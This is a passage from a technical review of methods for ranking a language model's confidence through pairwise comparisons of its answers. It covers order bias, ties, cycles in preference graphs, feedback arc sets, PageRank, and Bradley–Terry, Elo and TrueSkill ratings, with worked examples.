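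GPT-4o's decisions to decline also reflected this difference. Kumaran and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by how often GPT-4o got it right in 20 runs with the options shuffled. Difficulty added almost nothing to their predictions of when GPT-4o would decline once they accounted for its confidence in the answer it had chosen.

In their main prompt, Shrivastava and colleagues ask the model about answers it has already given. Steyvers and colleagues have the model choose before it answers, so they are asking which question is harder for it. The results are therefore not directly comparable, although both groups describe the task as comparing confidence.

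### Order bias

A model has an order bias if swapping the two questions changes its choice. Let p(A, B) be the probability that the model picks A when A comes first, and p(B, A) the probability that it picks B when B comes first. Without order bias, the two add up to 1. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, who study models as judges of written text, correct for the bias by averaging over both orders:

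corrected preference for A = ½ × [p(A, B) + 1 − p(B, A)]

Suppose the model picks A 88% of the time when A comes first, and picks B 50% of the time when B comes first. These figures add up to 138%, and a total above 100% means the model favors the first position. Averaging how often it picks A over both orders gives a corrected preference of ½ × (0.88 + 0.50) = 69%. This correctly identifies which option the model prefers but can understate how strongly. For example, if the first position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a choice, the model would pick A 73% of the time without the bias.

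Many commercial models return only a choice, without probabilities. Xiong and colleagues show every pair in both orders and count a win only if the model picks the same question both times. Otherwise each question gets half a point. Showing each pair once, in random order, is standard in research on perception and needs half as many queries. The random order keeps a preference for one position from systematically favoring particular questions, but it doesn't correct any individual choice.

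Shrivastava and colleagues' published algorithm lists each question before its random opponents and doesn't mention swapping them. If the prompts follow that order, every question comes first 15 times and second about 15 times, so most of the bias cancels out. But the number of times a question is drawn as an opponent varies, typically between 11 and 19, and the questions drawn most often would lose extra comparisons only because they came second more often.

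Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini picked the first question 55% of the time, which they describe as a minor tendency. If the model chose the same question in both orders of every pair, it would pick the first question 50% of the time. But a rate of 55% means that it picks whichever question comes first in at least 10% of pairs. Order could change its choice in more pairs than that, because pairs in which it picks whichever question comes second lower the average.

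Xiong and colleagues found that swapping the order of the two questions changed between 14% and 31% of the judgments, depending on the model and the exam. On one exam, Gemma 3 27B made the same choice in both orders for 82% of pairs, but only 54% of those choices were correct, barely better than guessing.

### Ties

The comparison prompt doesn't allow a tie. A model that is certain of both 2 + 2 = 4 and the capital of France must still pick one, and its choice will depend on something other than confidence. If the choice is random, it adds noise that averages out over many comparisons. But a consistent habit, such as always preferring arithmetic to geography, would rank some answers above others even though the model is equally confident in them. Easy tests contain many such ties. If a model answers 90% of the questions correctly, both answers are right in 81% of random pairs.

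Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that future prompts could allow ties. The model would then need a threshold for how close two confidences must be to count as equal. With a loose threshold, it might call most pairs ties, much as it might write "95" for most answers. This would bring back part of the problem that forced choice was meant to avoid.

Researchers can instead infer ties from the model's behavior. If the choice changes with the order of the questions, they can count the pair as a tie and give each question half a point. But an unstable choice isn't always a close call. In the medical study, choices did not become steadily more stable as the real gap in difficulty widened, although the models did become more accurate. Where token probabilities are available, the corrected preference gives a finer measure, and a value near 50% suggests that the model has no clear favorite. It doesn't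 show why, since the model could be sure of both answers or have guessed both.

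## The directed preference graph

A preference graph combines all of a model's confidence comparisons. Each node is a question together with the model's answer, and an arrow runs from the question the model is surer of to the other. If researchers repeat a comparison, they can weight the arrow by the share of trials in which the model picked the preferred question. If the model picks B over C in seven of ten trials, the arrow from B to C has a weight of 0.7. If it picks each question in exactly half of the trials, there is no arrow. Researchers should show the questions in each order equally often, so that order bias doesn't inflate the weight.

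### Five questions, compared in every pair

Suppose a model has answered five questions, three correctly, and has compared each pair of questions once. The ten comparisons give ten arrows, each with a weight of 1.

| Question | Model's answer | Surer than of | Less sure than of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | B, C, D, E | – |
| B | Right | C, E | A, D |
| C | Wrong | D, E | A, B |
| D | Right | B, E | A, C |
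| E | Wrong | – | A, B, C, D |

Six of the arrows connect a right answer and a wrong one, and five of those point from right to wrong. The exception is the arrow from C to D, where the model was surer of its wrong answer.

A is clearly at the top and E at the bottom, but B, C and D form a cycle. The model is surer of B than of C, of C than of D, and of D than of B. This violates transitivity, which requires the model to be surer of B than of D given the first two comparisons. If the model had one fixed level of confidence in each answer and always chose the higher, its choices would be transitive, so no five confidence figures can reproduce all ten arrows. The orderings A-B-C-D-E, A-C-D-B-E and A-D-B-C-E come closest, since each contradicts only one arrow.

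In each of these orderings, every question also beats the one directly after it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) includes a proof that every tournament, a graph with exactly one arrow between every pair of nodes, contains such a chain. The chain isn't evidence of an underlying order, because it would exist even if the direction of each arrow were decided by a coin flip.

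### Counting cycles

Counting three-way cycles is a better test of consistency. Three questions have three arrows between them, each pointing one of two ways, which makes eight possible patterns. Two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction, so a model choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

In a tournament, the number of cycles follows from the number of wins. A triple without a cycle has exactly one question that beats the other two, and a question with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cycles:

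three-way cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

In the example, the questions have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, so the formula gives 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1. Random choices would produce 2.5 cycles on average, but one or none 23% of the time, so five questions are too few to tell whether the model is choosing at random. Twenty questions form 1,140 triples, in which random choices would produce about 285 cycles, with a standard deviation of about 15. A model with only 150 cycles would clearly not be choosing at random.

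The test also works when the model compares only some pairs. If each of 250 questions is paired with 15 others chosen at random, roughly 4,000 of the 2.6 million triples have all three arrows. Shrivastava and colleagues, who used this design, report occasional circular preferences in their data.

A low count of cycles shows that the choices are consistent, but not that they reflect confidence. A model that always picked the shorter question would have no cycles. Even a model that ignored the questions could appear consistent. In its algorithm for building a preference graph, *Aligning with Logic* (2024) always shows the earlier item in the list first. A model that always picked the first item shown would then produce a transitive graph that reproduced the order of the list. Randomizing the order within each pair would expose this bias, because the model's rate of cycles would rise to about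 25%.

### Where cycles come from

The simplest cause of a cycle is noise. Suppose a model is surest of B, then C, then D. It picks B over C and C over D 70% of the time, and B over D 84% of the time because that gap is wider. A single round of comparisons would produce a cycle about 15% of the time. If the figures were 90% and 99%, this would fall to 2%. Such cycles tend to disappear when researchers repeat each comparison and draw the arrow to match the majority result.

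Near-ties are harder to remove. A model that is equally sure of three easy sums has no preference among them, so its choices form a cycle as often as coin flips do, and repetition only brings the weights closer to 0.5. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) examined such cases by having six models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. They showed each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the choice changed. The rate of strict cycles was then 0.0% for every model on both sets of texts. Much more often, one text tied with a second and the second with a third, but the first and third did not tie. This happened in 4% to 29% of triples, depending on the model and the texts. It need not be an error, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

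In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that most order-dependent choices were best treated as ties. Their model judged which of two texts expressed more certainty. That task is closer to the subject of this report, but the model still wasn't comparing its confidence in its own answers.

Inconsistency on close pairs does little harm to a ranking. In Brocai and Becker's readability test, Gemma 3 4B made the same choice in both orders for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Across all the models and texts, consistency on widely separated pairs predicted ranking quality much better than overall consistency did, so a model with fewer cycles doesn't necessarily give a better ranking.

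A cycle can also arise because a model uses more than one standard. Suppose it sometimes judges its confidence by how familiar the subject is, sometimes by how few steps the answer took, and sometimes by how easily it could rule out the alternatives. Each standard gives a consistent ordering:

- familiarity: B, C, D
- few steps: C, D, B
- weak alternatives: D, B, C

If the model uses each standard a third of the time, it picks B over C, C over D, and D over B in two-thirds of trials each. Repeating the trials makes this cycle more certain instead of removing it. The weights therefore help to identify the cause of a cycle. They settle near 0.67 on every edge of this one, but stay close to 0.5 when the options are nearly tied. If the cycle comes from noise around a single ordering, more trials eventually recover that ordering.

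In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise around a single ordering could explain models' inconsistent choices. Seven open-weight models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks covered the populations of US cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom to sacrifice to a runaway car. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

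The test uses the weights, so it can also detect inconsistencies that fall short of a cycle. If a model picks B over C 70% of the time and C over D 80% of the time, it should pick B over D at least 80% of the time, assuming it has a single ranking of the items and the same kind of noise for each. For nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than such noise could explain. They remained significant when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so order bias and differences in wording can't be the whole explanation.

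Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each choice comes from one of up to five orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B appeared to have several orderings of cities by population. Two of them, together accounting for 41% of its choices, ranked Denver third, while the most common ordering ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues interpret such results on factual tasks as confusion about particular items. Confidence comparisons could show the same pattern if a model recognizes the subject of a question on some trials but not on others.

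The evidence for several orderings is stronger for half-lives than for cities, where the more complex model predicted unseen comparisons little or no better than a single ordering did. The method can't distinguish several orderings from noise that affects related items together. None of the four tasks concerned confidence, so the idea that models compare their confidence by several standards remains a hypothesis. That hypothesis would fit the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that stated confidence and token probabilities reflect largely separate parts of a model's internal state.

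### Which pairs to compare

A set of n questions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many questions means about a hundred times as many comparisons. If each question is given a fixed number of random opponents instead, the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to n, but each question's share of wins is measured less precisely. With 15 opponents drawn for each question, a question appears in about 30 comparisons, counting those where it is drawn as an opponent, and its share of wins has a standard error of up to nine percentage points.

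Questions can be placed in a single ordering only if the graph is connected, meaning that a path of arrows, followed in either direction, links every pair of questions. Connecting n questions takes at least n − 1 arrows. If researchers compare law questions only with law questions and algebra questions only with algebra questions, they get two orderings that they can't merge. Shrivastava and colleagues compared each question only with others from the same test, so their 14 tests form 14 separate graphs. Researchers can't tell from these graphs whether a model is surer of its typical law answer than of its typical algebra answer. Adding some comparisons between tests would connect the graphs.

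A connected graph can still leave the order undetermined. If the only arrows run from A to B and from A to C, then B and C could come in either order. In a graph without cycles, the order is fully determined only if a chain of arrows passes through every question. Ratings instead require a path that follows the arrows from every question to every other. The five-question example doesn't meet this requirement because no arrow leads to A. The comparisons place A above the others but don't limit how far above.

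Researchers can use earlier results to choose the next pair instead of drawing opponents at random. A comparison is most informative when its outcome is hardest to predict. In the usual statistical models of comparisons, the information it provides about the gap between two ratings is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the favorite wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 when the favorite wins 90% of the time and about 0.01 when it wins 99% of the time. An even match therefore provides about 25 times as much information as one with a 99% favorite.

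Sorting algorithms reduce the number of comparisons in a similar way. If a model's choices were free of noise, merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, could order 250 questions with at most 1,745 comparisons, while the random design uses 3,750. But with a sorting algorithm, one wrong choice can put a question far from where it belongs.

Concentrating on close pairs has drawbacks too. Brocai and Becker found that order bias was strongest on such pairs, so researchers would need to show each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons. If researchers compare only neighbors in the current ranking, they may also take a long time to discover that a question is badly misplaced. Mixing in some random pairs would help catch such errors.

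### Removing arrows to break cycles

A graph with cycles can be turned into an ordering by removing the smallest set of arrows that leaves no cycles, called the minimum feedback arc set. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) explains the problem by placing the questions in a line. Arrows that point backwards contradict the order of the line, and removing them all leaves no cycles, so the task is to find the line with the fewest backward arrows.

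In the five-question example, removing any one of the three arrows in the cycle is enough. The choice matters, however, when the ordering is used to separate right answers from wrong ones:

| Arrow removed | Resulting order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| D to B | A, B, C, D, E | 0.83 |
| B to C | A, C, D, B, E | 0.67 |
| C to D | A, D, B, C, E | 1.00 |

All three solutions fit the model's choices equally well. A researcher who picked the last one because it scored best would be using the correct answers to construct the confidence ranking that those answers are meant to test. Averaging the three gives an AUROC of 0.83, the same as treating B, C and D as tied.

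Weights could help decide which arrow to remove. If the model picked B over C in 90% of trials, C over D in 80% and D over B in only 55%, the natural choice would be the arrow from D to B. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) suggests that an arrow in many cycles is also more likely to be wrong. If the model had mistakenly chosen E over A, for example, that arrow would form a three-way cycle with each of B, C and D, while none of the other arrows involved would be in more than two three-way cycles. This doesn't help with the original example, where all three arrows are in the same single cycle.

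Finding the minimum is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case quickly. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) considered using the minimum to measure cycles in language models' preferences but could not compute it for graphs of the size studied. Approximate methods are fast. A common one fills the line from both ends, putting a question with no incoming arrows in the next place at the front and one with no outgoing arrows in the next place at the back, then repeating this with the remaining questions. When neither kind is left, the next place at the front goes to the question with the largest surplus of outgoing over incoming arrows. In the example, the method places A first and E last. B, C and D then tie, so it picks one arbitrarily.

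The number of arrows removed can also measure consistency. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which studies models' tastes in names, cities and numbers, uses feedback arc sets to check how consistent the models are. The same method would work for confidence, and unlike the count of three-way cycles, it also covers longer loops. A natural baseline would be the number removed from graphs whose arrows point at random.

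### Ranking by random walks

Rank Centrality, a method developed by Sahand Negahban, Sewoong Oh and Devavrat Shah, keeps all the arrows. It uses a random walk, in which an imaginary walker moves from question to question. At each step, the walker picks one of the current question's opponents at random and moves there with a probability equal to the share of trials that the opponent won. The walker therefore tends to move towards questions that the model is surer of, and a question's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. Beating a strong opponent raises a question's score more than beating a weak one, because the walker visits strong opponents more often.

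Applied directly to the five-question example, the method gives A a score of 1 and every other question 0, because A never lost and a walker who reaches it can't leave. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, avoids this problem by occasionally moving the walker to a random node. If the walker follows the arrows backwards, from loser to winner, and jumps at random 15% of the time, A scores 0.35, B, C and D score 0.19 each, and E scores 0.09. The three questions in the cycle tie, whereas removing an arrow would have imposed an order that the comparisons don't support. The size of the gaps depends partly on how often the walker jumps, so the scores are not probabilities of being correct.

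Handling cycles explicitly doesn't guarantee a better ranking. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) tried PageRank and three other graph-based methods on models' comparisons of research papers. The Bradley–Terry model gave the best results overall. It fits a score to each item so that the scores predict the choices as well as possible.

Shrivastava and colleagues suggested the minimum feedback arc set, Rank Centrality and PageRank as future work, but no one appears to have published a test of any of them on confidence comparisons. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* uses Elo and TrueSkill, two rating systems designed for games. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates the choices directly, for example by checking how often the model picks the question it had given higher confidence.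 A first test would take little work, since the methods require only the choices that earlier studies have already collected.

### A confidence graph weighted by stated confidence

The closest attempt is a project called Differential Confidence Mapping, which appears in the appendix to *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). For that study, researchers carried out 43 project ideas, 19 from human experts and 24, including this one, from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

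The researcher took questions from four public tests and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write harder variants of each, including one that shifted the subject. GPT-4o then stated its confidence in each answer and chose which of two variants it was more confident of answering correctly. Each choice became an arrow weighted by the difference between the two stated confidences, rather than by the share of trials in which one variant was chosen over the other.

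Weighting each arrow by the difference in stated confidence brings back the weakness that comparisons are meant to avoid. If GPT-4o states 95% for both answers, the arrow between them has a weight of zero, however clearly the model prefers one. If the model prefers the answer with the lower stated confidence, the arrow gets more weight the more that preference disagrees with the stated confidences.

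The project next used node2vec, which takes random walks through a graph and assigns similar coordinates to nodes that often appear near each other on the walks. To adjust the confidence in an answer to a new question, the project estimated the question's coordinates from the 30 most similar questions and measured the distance d to the nearest node. It then subtracted exp(−αd) from the stated confidence, with α set to about 1,000, and rescaled the result to match accuracy on other questions. The table compares the best main setting with two simpler methods.

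| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.814 | 0.151 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.818 | 0.141 | 0.019 | 0.7 |
| Confidence graph (α = 1,100) | 0.814 | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.8 |

The project's report claims that the graph gives the best selective prediction because its AUC is 0.8. The report describes this figure as the selective accuracy AUC, but at an accuracy of 81.4%, a random ordering would also score about 0.8. The 0.5 for rescaled stated confidence is about the lowest value possible, and would mean that nearly every wrong answer ranked above every right one. The AUC column may really show AUROC, but an AUROC of 0.8 doesn't fit the graph method's Brier score of 0.151. Assigning 81.4% confidence to every answer would give the same Brier score (0.814 × 0.186 = 0.151), so the adjusted confidence seems to have contained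 almost no information about which answers were right.

The formula suggests why the two rows are nearly identical. With α at 1,100, the amount subtracted is already below 0.0001 at a distance of 0.01, so the graph affects only questions that land almost exactly on an existing node. For the others, the method only rescales stated confidence. When the graph does affect a question, it lowers confidence because a similar question exists, whether or not the model was sure of that similar question or answered it correctly. This step doesn't use the directions of the arrows, which record the result of each comparison.

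Expert reviewers gave the finished project an average overall score of 2.3 out of 10, down from 5.3 for the original proposal. The average for all the completed AI ideas was 3.4.

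## From the graph to a score for each question

The methods researchers have used on confidence comparisons come from games and sports. They treat each question as a player and each comparison as a match, won by the question the model is surer of. They then calculate a rating for every question from the results. Shrivastava and colleagues tried three methods. Bradley–Terry fits the ratings to all the comparisons at once, Elo adjusts them after each comparison, and TrueSkill also adjusts them after each comparison but tracks how uncertain each rating is.

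### Bradley–Terry

Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. It gives each question a positive strength s and assumes that the language model picks question i over question j with probability

P(i over j) = s(i) / (s(i) + s(j))

A question with three times the strength of another should therefore win three-quarters of their matches. Calculations are easier with the logarithm of the strength, θ = ln s, which turns the formula into

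P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ(j) − θ(i)))

The difference between two log-ratings gives the odds that the model picks one question over the other. A difference of 0 means even odds. A difference of 1 means odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 means 7.4 to 1, or 88%. These odds describe which question the model picks, not whether its answers are right. A model that reliably distinguishes 95% confidence from 94% could produce the same gap in ratings as one that often fails to distinguish 90% from 50%.

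Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant k to every log-rating changes nothing:

(θ(i) + k) − (θ(j) + k) = θ(i) − θ(j)

Log-ratings of 1, 0 and −1 predict the same choices as 101, 100 and 99. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways to choose the zero point, such as making the log-ratings average zero. A log-rating of zero then means average for this set of questions, whether the set is easy or hard.

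The best-fitting ratings make the observed choices most probable. Under these ratings, each question's expected number of wins (the sum of its win probabilities over all its matches) equals its actual number. Researchers who have token probabilities or repeated trials can enter fractions of a win, so a question picked 70% of the time gets 0.7. Qian and colleagues point out that whole wins can work better when the probabilities contradict one another, because fitting to fractions may amplify the noise.

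In the five-question example, no finite ratings meet this condition. A won all four of its matches, but its expected number of wins is below four at any finite rating. Raising A's log-rating from 1 to 5 above those of B, C and D increases its chance of beating each of them from 73% to 99.3%, and every further increase improves the fit slightly. E never won, so lowering its rating always improves the fit too. Finite ratings therefore require a path of arrows from every question to every other, a rule that Fang and colleagues trace to a 1957 result by Lester Ford.

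Real sets of questions can easily break this rule. A question that would win against 95% of the others has a 21% chance of winning every one of 30 random comparisons.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for extreme ratings. Shrivastava and colleagues choose the log-ratings that maximize

Σ ln P(winner over loser) − (λ/2) × Σ θ(i)²

The first sum is over the comparisons and the second over the questions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The condition for the best fit becomes

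actual wins − expected wins = λ × θ(i)

Summing this equation over all questions gives zero on the left, because the actual and expected wins both total the number of matches. The log-ratings must therefore average zero, so the penalty also sets the center of the scale, as Glickman (2026) notes in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*.

The example can now be solved. B, C and D each beat E, lost to A, and won one match and lost one among themselves, so they get the same rating. Reversing every arrow would swap A and E and leave the other three with the same records, so B, C and D must be at 0, with A at some value a and E at −a. For λ = 1, the condition for A is

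4 − 3 / (1 + exp(−a)) − 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)) = a

The solution is a ≈ 0.96. At that value, A has a 72% chance of beating each of B, C and D and an 87% chance of beating E, so A's expected number of wins is 3.04. This is 0.96 below A's actual four wins, as the condition requires.

| Question | Model's answer | Wins | Log-rating (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 4 | 0.96 |
| B | Right | 2 | 0 |
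| C | Wrong | 2 | 0 |
| D | Right | 2 | 0 |
| E | Wrong | 0 | −0.96 |

B, C and D tie, as they did under PageRank, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. But Bradley–Terry can't represent the cycle. It would predict a 50% chance for each match between B, C and D even if the model had repeated the same circular choices a thousand times. With 250 questions, it reduces the probabilities for 31,125 pairs to 249 independent numbers and loses any circular pattern.

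Glickman suggests judging the size of a penalty by the equal numbers of extra wins and losses that would have nearly the same effect, if every question had them against a phantom opponent whose rating is fixed at zero. At λ = 1, that is about two wins and two losses per question, which is a lot for questions with only four real matches. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) uses one fictitious win and one fictitious loss, which would put A at 1.45.

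Shrivastava and colleagues' default is λ = 0.01, equivalent to about a fiftieth of a win and a fiftieth of a loss. A and E then move out to 4.25 and −4.25, and the predicted chance that the model picks A over B rises from 72% to 99%. (Their default also stops the fitting after at most five steps, which could be before the scores get that far.) Ten comparisons are too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth. Both penalties put the questions in the same order, but the distance between an unbeaten question and the rest depends mostly on the penalty.

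### Elo

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his system for chess in 1959. It uses the same win probability as Bradley–Terry in different units:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(j) − R(i)) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-rating equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses this conversion with 1500 as the average, which would put A at 1667, E at 1333 and the other three at 1500.

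Elo starts every question at the same rating and goes through the comparisons one by one. If P is the probability it gave the winner before the match, the update is

R(winner) ← R(winner) + K × (1 − P)

R(loser) ← R(loser) − K × (1 − P)

An expected win moves the ratings a little and an upset moves them a lot. The constant K sets the size of the steps.

Shrivastava and colleagues print the win probability with the two ratings swapped, as 1 / (1 + 10^((s(i) − s(j)) / K)), which gives the higher-rated question the lower chance of winning. With K = 400, a question rated 1200 that beats one rated 800 should gain 36 points, because the correct formula gives it a 91% chance of winning. The printed formula gives it a 9% chance, so it would gain 364 points and pull further ahead after every expected win. Their published algorithm has the ratings in the right order, so the error is probably only in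 the text.

Like the printed formula, the algorithm uses K both in the exponent, where it sets the scale, and in the update, where it sets the step size. The default is 400 for both. *GenArena* (2026), which ranks image generators, writes the formula with a separate symbol for the scale. Chess systems use much smaller steps, and *TrueSkill* describes a K of 24 as a good, stable choice.

The value of K makes a large difference. Suppose two questions both start at 1000. With K = 24, one comparison moves the winner to 1012 and the loser to 988, and the winner's predicted chance in a rematch is 53%. With K = 400, the same comparison moves them to 1200 and 800, and the predicted chance is 91%.

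When K is also the scale, it doesn't affect how sensitive the scores are to the outcomes, although Shrivastava and colleagues write that it does. Doubling K doubles every step, but it also doubles the rating gap that corresponds to given odds, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. All the ratings spread out from 1000 by the same factor, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 removes that factor. To make the method less sensitive, researchers would have to lower the step while leaving the scale at 400.

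Large steps give the most recent matches too much influence. The table shows the Elo ratings for the five-question example after one pass with K = 400 and every rating starting at 1000. The first column of ratings comes from processing A's wins first, then those of B, C and D. The second comes from processing the same ten comparisons in reverse order.

| Question | Model's answer | A's wins first | Reverse order |
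|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 1403 | 1544 |
| B | Right | 813 | 1138 |
| C | Wrong | 1092 | 930 |
| D | Right | 1054 | 818 |
| E | Wrong | 639 | 570 |
| AUROC | | 0.67 | 0.83 |

B finishes fourth in one column and second in the other, although the model made the same choices in both. In the first order, B's late loss to D lowers its score by 388 points. With a step of 24 and a scale of 400, the same order leaves B, C and D within three points of one another.

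Shrivastava and colleagues' algorithm goes through the comparisons question by question, in the order it collected them, and by default makes only one pass. Averaging the scores over several random orders would reduce the effect of order. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) adds Bradley–Terry to its Elo rankings because Bradley–Terry fits all the comparisons at once, so the result doesn't depend on their order.

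The two methods are otherwise closely related. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) explains that an Elo update is one step of stochastic gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry fit, which moves the ratings in the direction that makes the latest result more probable. Many passes with small steps therefore approach the Bradley–Terry ratings, if finite ones exist. In the example they don't, and A would gain points on every pass without end. Stopping early then limits how extreme the ratings become, as the penalty does. Where Shrivastava and colleagues had enough spare questions, they used between 1 and 20 passes, choosing the number that gave the best selective accuracy AUC on those questions.

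### Why the average Elo rating never moves

Each comparison moves points from the losing question to the winning one, so the sum of all ratings stays constant, as *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) points out. If 250 questions start at 1000, their average is still 1000 after any number of comparisons. In the table above, both columns average 1000 despite their different orders. A model that is nearly certain of every answer therefore ends up with the same average as a model that is guessing throughout.

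The update printed in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* would break this rule. The paper gives the win probability with the correct sign, but it subtracts K × P from the loser instead of K × (1 − P). When a question rated 1200 beats one rated 800, the winner would gain 36 points and the loser would lose 364. The average rating would fall whenever the favorite won. This is probably a misprint too, since the winner gains exactly what the loser loses in any standard version of Elo.

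### TrueSkill

Microsoft researchers developed TrueSkill to match players on Xbox Live. It describes what is known about each question's rating by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In each match a question's performance varies around its true rating with standard deviation β, and the better performance wins. The probability of a win is

P(i over j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / c), where c² = 2β² + σ(i)² + σ(j)²

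and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When two ratings are uncertain, c is large and the prediction stays closer to 50%.

After a match between a winner w and a loser l, with no draws allowed, the updates are

μ(w) ← μ(w) + (σ(w)² / c) × v

μ(l) ← μ(l) − (σ(l)² / c) × v

σ² ← σ² × (1 − (σ² / c²) × v × (v + t)), for each question

Here t = (μ(w) − μ(l)) / c is the winner's lead before the match, and v = φ(t) / Φ(t), where φ is the normal density. The value of v is large after an upset and close to zero after an expected win, so it has the same role as 1 − P in Elo.

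Shrivastava and colleagues use the standard starting values of μ = 25, σ = 8.33 and β = 4.17. When two new questions meet, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. Later matches move the ratings less because σ is smaller, whereas Elo's K stays fixed.

The update also depends on which question's score is known more precisely. Suppose a new question with σ = 8.33 beats one with the same mean whose σ has shrunk to 2. The new question gains 5.3 points and the established one loses 0.3. The average of the means can therefore change, unlike the average Elo rating. This change reflects how much information there is about each question, not the model's overall confidence.

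TrueSkill needs no separate penalty, because the starting distribution keeps an unbeaten question at a finite rating. The order of the comparisons can still affect the result, for two reasons. The method approximates each updated distribution by a normal one before processing the next match. It also adds a little uncertainty over time, in case a player's skill has changed, which gives older matches less weight. The added uncertainty makes sense for people who practice, but a model's answers don't change while it compares them.

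Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on matches from the video game Halo 2. TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner in 32.4% of one-on-one games, compared with 33.2% for Elo. The gap was wider for closely matched players. They also plotted the progress of two highly rated players, whose TrueSkill ratings stabilized sooner than their Elo ratings.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* uses only the mean, μ, as the confidence score and discards the standard deviation, σ. Xbox Live instead displayed μ − 3σ, so that only players with a solid record could reach the top of the table. Applied to questions, that rule would rank an answer low if the model had rarely compared it. Researchers could also leave the scores unchanged and use σ to see which questions need more comparisons.

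### Stretching the ratings from 0 to 1

Elo ratings near 1000 and TrueSkill means near 25 don't look like confidence levels. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore rescale the ratings r from each method so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

score(i) = (r(i) − lowest r) / (highest r − lowest r)

Rescaling turns the log-ratings 0.96, 0 and −0.96 into 1, 0.5 and 0. It gives the same scores for 4.25, 0 and −4.25, so the choice of penalty doesn't affect the scores in this example. In the published algorithm, however, Bradley–Terry returns the strengths exp(θ) instead of the log-ratings, and rescaling the strengths gives quite different scores.

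| Quantity rescaled | A | B, C and D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of wins | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Log-rating, λ = 1 or 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strength, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Strength, λ = 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

All four rows rank the questions identically, so they have the same AUROC and selective accuracy AUC. But if the scores were read as probabilities, the model would appear to be 50% sure of B in one row and 1% sure in another. This is a problem for any claim of overconfidence based on the scores.

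Rescaling also means that one question's rating can change the other questions' scores. Suppose the Elo ratings run from 800 to 1200, so that a question rated 1100 gets a score of 0.75. If the top rating were 1600 instead, that question's score would drop to 0.375, even though its own rating and the model's confidence in it were unchanged. An unusually low rating would raise the other scores.

The two questions that set the ends of the scale have some of the least reliable ratings. A question that has won every match could be slightly or vastly stronger than the rest, so its rating depends heavily on the penalty, the number of passes or the starting distribution. Replacing each rating with its percentile rank would reduce the effect of extreme questions on the other scores, but it would discard the sizes of the gaps between ratings.

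### Cost, and when counting wins is enough

None of the three methods takes much computing, and all take far less than the 3,750 calls to the language model that produce the comparisons. Elo needs one short calculation per comparison on each pass, and Herbrich and colleagues found that TrueSkill took at most twice as long. Bradley–Terry goes through all the comparisons at every step of the fitting, but this is still a small job for 250 questions. Elo and TrueSkill can add a new comparison with a single update, while Bradley–Terry has to be fitted again.

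If the model compares every pair the same number of times, penalized Bradley–Terry always puts the questions in the same order as their wins. This is because, at the best fit, a question's actual wins equal its expected wins plus λ × θ, and both terms increase with its log-rating, θ. Anyone who needs only the order, for example to calculate an AUROC, can then count wins and skip the fitting.

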